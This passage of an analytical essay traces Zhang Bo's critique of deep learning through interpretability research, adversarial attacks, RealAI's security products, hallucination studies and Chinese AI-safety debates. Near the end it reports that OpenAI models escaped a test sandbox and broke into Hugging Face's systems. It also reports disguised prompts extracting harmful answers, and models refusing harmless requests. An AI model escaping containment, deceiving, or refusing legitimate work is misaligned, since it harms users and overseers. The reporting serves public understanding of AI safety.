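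That work used a second network to translate the model's activity into readable features, because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In 2026 several groups questioned whether this translation was necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a computation as sparsely as the translated features do.

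In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost no neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, was easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, part of the opacity came from design faults that engineers could fix without adding knowledge.

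The most relevant results for the bird neuron come from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026). Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also asked what each neuron contributes to the output, and tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

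On this view, the VGG-16 neuron's behavior looks more consistent. It responded both to real birds' heads and to altered bottles that the network classified as birds, and it may have pushed the network toward the label "bird" each time. If so, the neuron was readable even though the network was easy to fool, so explainability and robustness can be less closely linked than the 2020 argument suggests.

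The new results don't yet give a full account of a decision. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested one Qwen model by keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected, and prediction error rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold. A person therefore has more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one is clear.

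Reading neurons is also not always the best way to catch a problem. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and towards more immediate safety work, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

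Zhang's criticism that deep learning is opaque was fair in 2020 but is now too strong. Researchers can often explain what a neuron or a step in a computation does, but they can't yet explain most decisions of a large model from beginning to end.

### Patterns that people can't see

The best-known challenge to the argument's account of fragility appeared a year before the 2020 paper. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on patterns that are real but too faint for people to notice. For a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if

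E[y · f(x)] > 0,

meaning that it points to the right label on average. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

If a feature favors the correct answer by 0.1 on average and an attacker can shift it by 0.3, its worst-case average is −0.2. The feature therefore helps with ordinary pictures but can favor the wrong answer under attack.

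To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures so that a network assigned each one to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the pictures with those classes. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person, since a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 it got about 63% right, where guessing gives 10%. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats.

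The result supports the idea of a gap between feature space and semantic space, because the new network learned from patterns people can't see. But it counts against step 4, because these patterns carried over to new pictures, so a network that uses them is generalising well in the ordinary sense. More or cleaner data may not remove the weakness, since the patterns would still be there. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robust and interpretable models will need human assumptions built into their training. This is close to Zhang's remedy, although adversarial training already builds in some of these assumptions by training the network to ignore certain small changes.

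### Go programs and proof checkers

Zhang and colleagues count AlphaGo as the peak of second-generation AI, but programs like it already contain a symbolic part. These programs store the exact rules of Go and search through possible sequences of moves, while a neural network scores moves and positions. If explicit search were enough to make a program robust, they should be hard to fool.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was so poor at normal Go that amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned to use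 the same strategy without a computer's help. Later defences, including training against the attack, stopped the known versions but not newly trained opponents.

The search failed because it relied on the network to choose which moves to examine and to judge the results, so it mostly shared the network's blind spots. A defender of Zhang can reply that search is not knowledge, and that KataGo lacked a sound concept of when a group of stones is safe. That is plausible, but it means a hybrid system needs the right knowledge in the right place.

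Mathematics offers a more successful combination. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, found with the company's model Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day.

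This can be read as a success for second-generation AI. After practising on millions of problems, AlphaProof's network solved the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. It did so without the dual-space model's step of raising features to symbols. If learning at scale can produce reasoning of this quality, the 2020 paper's claim that neither approach can reach real intelligence alone looks weaker.

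But such proofs are also an example of symbols making learning reliable. Lean's checker applies fixed rules that people wrote, and it accepts or rejects each step regardless of the network's confidence. KataGo's network guides the search, whereas a network that produces Lean proofs has no influence over whether they are accepted. This supports Zhang's general claim that data-driven systems need to be paired with symbolic ones when errors matter, but it gives less support to the specific 2020 design, which merges symbols and vectors inside one system.

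Lean also provides only part of what Zhang wanted. A person can trust a long Lean proof without understanding it, so the checker provides reliability but not explainability. The checker works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a correct proof. Engineers have no comparable definition of what counts as a picture of a stop sign, so they can't build the same kind of checker for a self-driving car's vision.

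## From a laboratory flaw to a safety problem, 2021 to 2026

Zhang worries about AI systems that fail at the job people gave them, such as a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign. In May 2019 Zhang's reason was that people could not trust AI with safety-critical work unless it was comprehensible. In the 2020 interview the reason was that deep learning was so easy to deceive, which left it open to attack. In July 2023 Zhang said that errors were inevitable in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. This implies that the fault is in the method itself, and that better engineering could make errors rarer but never remove them.

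Safety also became part of what Zhang meant by third-generation AI. Zhang and colleagues call for AI that is safe, trustworthy, reliable and extensible in the abstract of their 2020 paper. In the Science and Technology Daily report *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出*, Ma (2021) defined Zhang's concept as safe, reliable and trustworthy AI. This definition left out the combination of data with knowledge. Almost any developer could share the remaining aim, which also suited a company with products to sell.

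### RealAI

RealAI (瑞莱智慧), founded in Beijing in 2018, sells AI security products. Leiphone profiled the company under a headline that included the phrase "walking out of Tsinghua". According to Ma, Tian Tian is its chief executive and Zhang is its chief scientist. Zhang's article on the post-deep-learning era came out in 2017, before the company existed, so his critique of deep learning did not originate with the business.

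In RealAI's best-known demonstration, in January 2021, its researchers tried to unlock 20 phones that recognised their owner by face. Someone other than the owner put on spectacle frames with a printed pattern and unlocked 19 of them, all Android models, in about 15 minutes. Only an iPhone 11 stayed locked. RealAI ran and publicised the test itself, and the result is weak evidence of how often a stranger would succeed, but it showed that the attack worked on ordinary consumer products. The iPhone probably stayed locked because it measures the depth of a face with infrared light, which a flat printed pattern doesn't easily imitate. If so, an extra sensor protected the phone without any of the human knowledge that Zhang thinks AI needs.

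At the 2021 World Internet Conference, RealAI showed a "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI platform. According to China Daily, the platform is based on Zhang's theory of third-generation AI, and RealAI developed most of it with technical support from Tsinghua. Customers used it in government, finance, industry and critical infrastructure. China Daily calls the technology world-leading and its benefits great, but gives no measurements.

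The platform covered attacks and defences, privacy computing, and the detection of deepfakes, which are faces or voices forged with deep learning. Only the work on attacks and defences corresponds closely to the 2020 argument. Privacy computing addresses a different problem, how organisations can analyse data without revealing it to one another. China Daily's description also includes no symbolic reasoning, which Zhang had considered essential. The platform looks more like a set of tools for testing and protecting second-generation AI than an example of third-generation AI.

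RealAI released its deepfake detector, DeepReal, in July 2021. Ma reports an accuracy above 99% on academic datasets and on forgeries made with popular methods, at 30 milliseconds a frame. That may not be enough in practice if forgeries are rare. If one picture in 1,000 is forged, and the detector is right about 99% of forged pictures and 99% of genuine ones, then out of 100,000 pictures it would catch 99 of the 100 forgeries and wrongly flag 999 genuine pictures. Only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Tang Jiayu, a RealAI vice-president, told Ma that new forgery methods kept appearing and that detectors would have to keep changing. Zhang and colleagues had described the same contest between attack and defence for image classifiers.

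The company had a clear commercial interest in the diagnosis. Tian told Ma that security problems such as deepfakes were the AI industry's current bottleneck, and Tang advised regulators to set up specialist detection teams, which would need products like DeepReal. In June 2024 RealAI launched RealBelieve, which warns users about AI-generated content as they browse or watch video. TMTPOST's *China’s RealAI Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* quotes Tian as saying at the launch that if people did not deal with AI safety now, they might not get another chance.

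RealAI also took part in producing a national framework for AI security, *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei Liang, Wei Wei and colleagues, 2020), written under the guidance of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau. RealAI is first on the list of participating organisations, ahead of Baidu and Tencent. The writers included Tang and Dong Yinpeng, the central figure in the Tsinghua attacks, but not Zhang. In these accounts, Zhang supplied the theory and served as chief scientist, while others built and sold the products.

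### ChatGPT and the university song

In July 2023 Zhang spoke about ChatGPT at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Wenhui Daily's *大模型与生成式人工智能将带来三大变革* (2023) reports that Zhang had asked an early version for the lyrics of Tsinghua's university song, and it confidently made them up. Zhang typed in the correct lyrics, but ChatGPT still made them up when he asked again on later occasions.

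A language model predicts text piece by piece, which explains both parts of this story. If it chose each of a song's 100 characters correctly 99% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting the whole song right. Lyrics have to be exact, so a near miss that would be acceptable in an essay counts as an error. A user's correction normally stays in that conversation and does not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without it.

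Zhang named three defects in ChatGPT. First, he said, it produces nonsense, and such errors are inevitable. Researchers call this hallucination, meaning a fluent but false statement from a language model. Second, its output depends heavily on the prompt, the text a user types in, so a change of wording can lead to a completely different answer. This resembles the fragility of image classifiers, except that rewording a question can change its meaning, while an imperceptible change to a picture does not change what it shows. Third, it doesn't detect its own errors and has trouble correcting them.

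But Zhang was also much more positive about the technology than in 2020. Wenhui Daily reports that he saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in ChatGPT and called it one step towards that goal. He thought the main breakthrough was that one program could do many tasks in many fields, whereas the first two generations of AI had handled single tasks in limited fields. His 2020 complaint that deep learning was hard to extend to new fields no longer applied to language models, although he said they had reached the goal only in language.

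Zhang credited three techniques: word vectors, the transformer (the network design behind these models, which calculates how relevant each word is to the others) and training by predicting the next word. Together, he said, they let machines treat text as knowledge and no longer just as data. This was a change from the 2020 paper, which stressed how much meaning a word loses when it becomes a vector.

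The change makes Zhang's remedy less clear. He still wanted to add knowledge to data, algorithms and computing power, and to develop a third generation of AI that was safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable. But if a model can acquire knowledge by predicting text, adding knowledge may only mean more of the same training. The looser meaning of "knowledge" also makes the theory harder to test, because nearly any success could count in its favour, whereas in 2020 a successful program without symbolic reasoning would have counted against it.

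Zhang also asked researchers to find out how these models work inside, which he called the "golden key" to further progress. He thought a general theory of AI might now be possible, because programs were no longer tied to one field.

In October 2026 the chip designer Deng Zhonghan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, also blamed hallucination and opacity on statistical prediction, and proposed a remedy close to Zhang Bo's plan of 2020. Zhang Shoulin (2026) reports in *中国工程院士邓中翰：将CPU所承载的规则约束嵌入大模型底层，可减少AI幻觉* that Deng wants one part of a chip to run the learned model and another to apply rules about logic, cause and physical conditions. Deng's team makes such chips and ran a DeepSeek model on a single one in 2025, but Deng gave no figure for how much the rules reduce hallucination.

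### Testing the three defects

Adversarial pictures still worked on the chatbots of 2023. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong Yinpeng and colleagues at Tsinghua and RealAI altered pictures using models they had full access to, then gave them to commercial chatbots. Google's Bard described the pictures wrongly 22% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. Attacks built on one model still transferred to others, as they had with MI-FGSM in 2017, even though the models were now much larger.

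In 2025 Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% for an attack on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1. The attack was meant to make a model describe a different picture chosen by the researchers, which is harder than causing just any mistake. OpenAI has since replaced those models, but the results are strong evidence that up to 2025 making models larger and more capable had not fixed the weakness in vision, as Zhang would have predicted.

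Text-only tests also support Zhang's complaint about prompts. In July 2026 researchers in China, led by Zhao Lin of the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, published a comparison of 38 Chinese and foreign language models. *安全与普惠如何平衡？* (Guangming Online, 2026) reports that the test used 313 high-risk questions about science and technology. Asked directly, the models gave a harmful answer 7.6% of the time. When the testers disguised the requests, the rate rose to between 26.5% and 53.8%, depending on the disguise.

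Making the models stricter would not solve this, because they lacked a good way to tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Among the disguised requests, they refused 30.6% of those with a harmless purpose and answered 29.7% of those with a malicious one. Stricter models would help fewer attackers but turn away more legitimate users, and more lenient models would do the reverse. Zhang's critics might say that people also struggle to judge a stranger's purpose from a short message. The test is therefore partly about judging intentions, which a model doesn't need to do to recognize a stop sign in an adversarial picture.

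The same test exposes a problem with Zhang's 2023 demand that results be correct. The researchers checked the models' answers against a collection of scientific literature and encyclopedia entries and found 80.5% of them fairly reliable. But 55.1% of all answers were both fairly reliable and at high risk of misuse, so about two-thirds of the reliable answers could also help someone do harm. Zhao pointed out that a more accurate answer to a malicious request may be more dangerous. Eliminating hallucination would therefore make a model more useful to people with bad intentions as well as to everyone else.

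The evidence on hallucination only partly supports Zhang. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues explain why a model that has only learned to predict text will make some factual errors. Many facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, can't be worked out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem, because new text brings new rare facts. This fits Zhang's claim that errors are built into the method.

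But Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. They blame tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Under that rule a guess can only help. They propose to announce a confidence level t and to take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects

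p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points. A model with an even chance of being right would lose 4 points on average by guessing, and would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

OpenAI's own figures show how much this can matter. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini almost never declined to answer and got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. By this measure, the newer model had no more factual knowledge, but it made about a third as many errors. So it must have had some signal of when it was likely to be wrong, which Zhang had said ChatGPT lacked. The gain didn't require a separate store of human knowledge. However, a system that declines half the questions is of limited use to someone who needs an answer.

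### The AGI-Next talk and the fear of losing control

By 2026 the public argument about AI safety in China had widened from systems that fail at their tasks to include systems that pursue a task in ways nobody intended. Zhang addressed the second subject on 10 January 2026, in the closing talk at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit that Tsinghua held with the AI company Zhipu. The English version of his talk in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) doesn't mention adversarial examples or hallucination, but ChinaTalk cut the day's discussions by about half, so their absence doesn't mean Zhang had lost interest in them.

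Zhang said that people want AI to take on more complex tasks but also fear that it may surpass them and become a new kind of "subject", an agent in its own right. He described three levels of subject. The first is a machine that acts, which already exists and which Zhang welcomed because it is useful. The second is a machine that can bear responsibility for what it does. None can yet, and he thought that building one would be very hard technically. The third, which Zhang said people fear most, is a machine with consciousness and experience. He said that people who run companies could concentrate on the first two.

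An incident six months later didn't fit this division well. Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026) report in *人工智能安全风险凸显 业内专家共议“让AI做成好事”* that OpenAI admitted its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models' ability to act, the level that Zhang had said people actively welcome, is enough to explain this, whether or not they were conscious.

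Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who was not part of the 2020 argument, thought the incident suggested that AI had already crossed some "red lines". He and other scientists had drawn five of these in 2024, including self-replication, seeking power and deception. Cheng (2026), in *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够*, reports that he worried most about a model designed without malice that does unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He was also alarmed that a general-purpose model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

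Zhang Hongjiang saw danger in a correct answer to a very hard problem because it showed how much the machine could do. This is nearly the reverse of Zhang Bo's original worry in 2020, that wrong answers were dangerous because they showed how little the machine understood. The remedies also differ, since training that makes a classifier more robust doesn't limit what an agent may do, and a locked-down test environment doesn't help a car read a damaged sign.

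Both worries apply when an unreliable system can act by itself. At a Beijing forum in July 2026, Chen Xiaoping of the University of Science and Technology of China said that the opacity of generative AI, combined with agents' ability to carry out tasks, makes accidents in production routine and makes it unclear who is responsible. An agent that misunderstands a limit on its task may break it without trying to escape. If the system is opaque, it is hard to tell a misunderstanding from a deliberate act, so Zhang Bo's demand for explainability matters for both problems.

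Zhang Bo was sceptical about alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values. At AGI-Next he said that people are greedy and deceptive, that machines originally had neither trait, and that humans are clearly not the highest standard. The objection is fair if alignment means copying human conduct. But language models learn from what people write, so they can pick up these traits without any alignment. Zeng Yi, another speaker at the July forum, called AI a mirror of human society. Zeng's team had catalogued 176 patterns of negative human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models. The team expected many risks still to emerge.

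Zhang's own priority was to govern people, both the researchers who build AI and those who use it. He thought much of this responsibility fell to entrepreneurs, who should make AI as widely available as water or electricity. He also said that before large language models appeared, he had strongly opposed his students starting businesses, but that he now thought the most outstanding students should. His earlier opposition is a little surprising, since he was chief scientist of a Tsinghua start-up by 2021.

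### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

Chinese leaders use almost the same words as Zhang and RealAI. At the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be a trusted tool of humanity and must always remain under human control. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, explains that "trusted" means safe, reliable and controllable, and adds that China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had called for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness.

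Zhang spoke about safe, trustworthy, controllable and reliable AI three months before that initiative, but the timing is not evidence that his speech influenced it. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 had already called for "safe, reliable and controllable" development, three years before Zhang and colleagues published their argument. It is at least as likely that RealAI took its platform's name from official language, which would have made sense for a company selling to government.

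Zhang and Xinhua also use the same words for different aims. When Zhang asked for controllable AI in 2023, he was complaining that a chatbot's output might not meet the user's requirements. The risks in Xinhua's commentary include bias, the abuse of data and the danger that AI escapes control and harms human welfare. The commentary proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent these, but doesn't call for a new kind of AI that combines data with knowledge.
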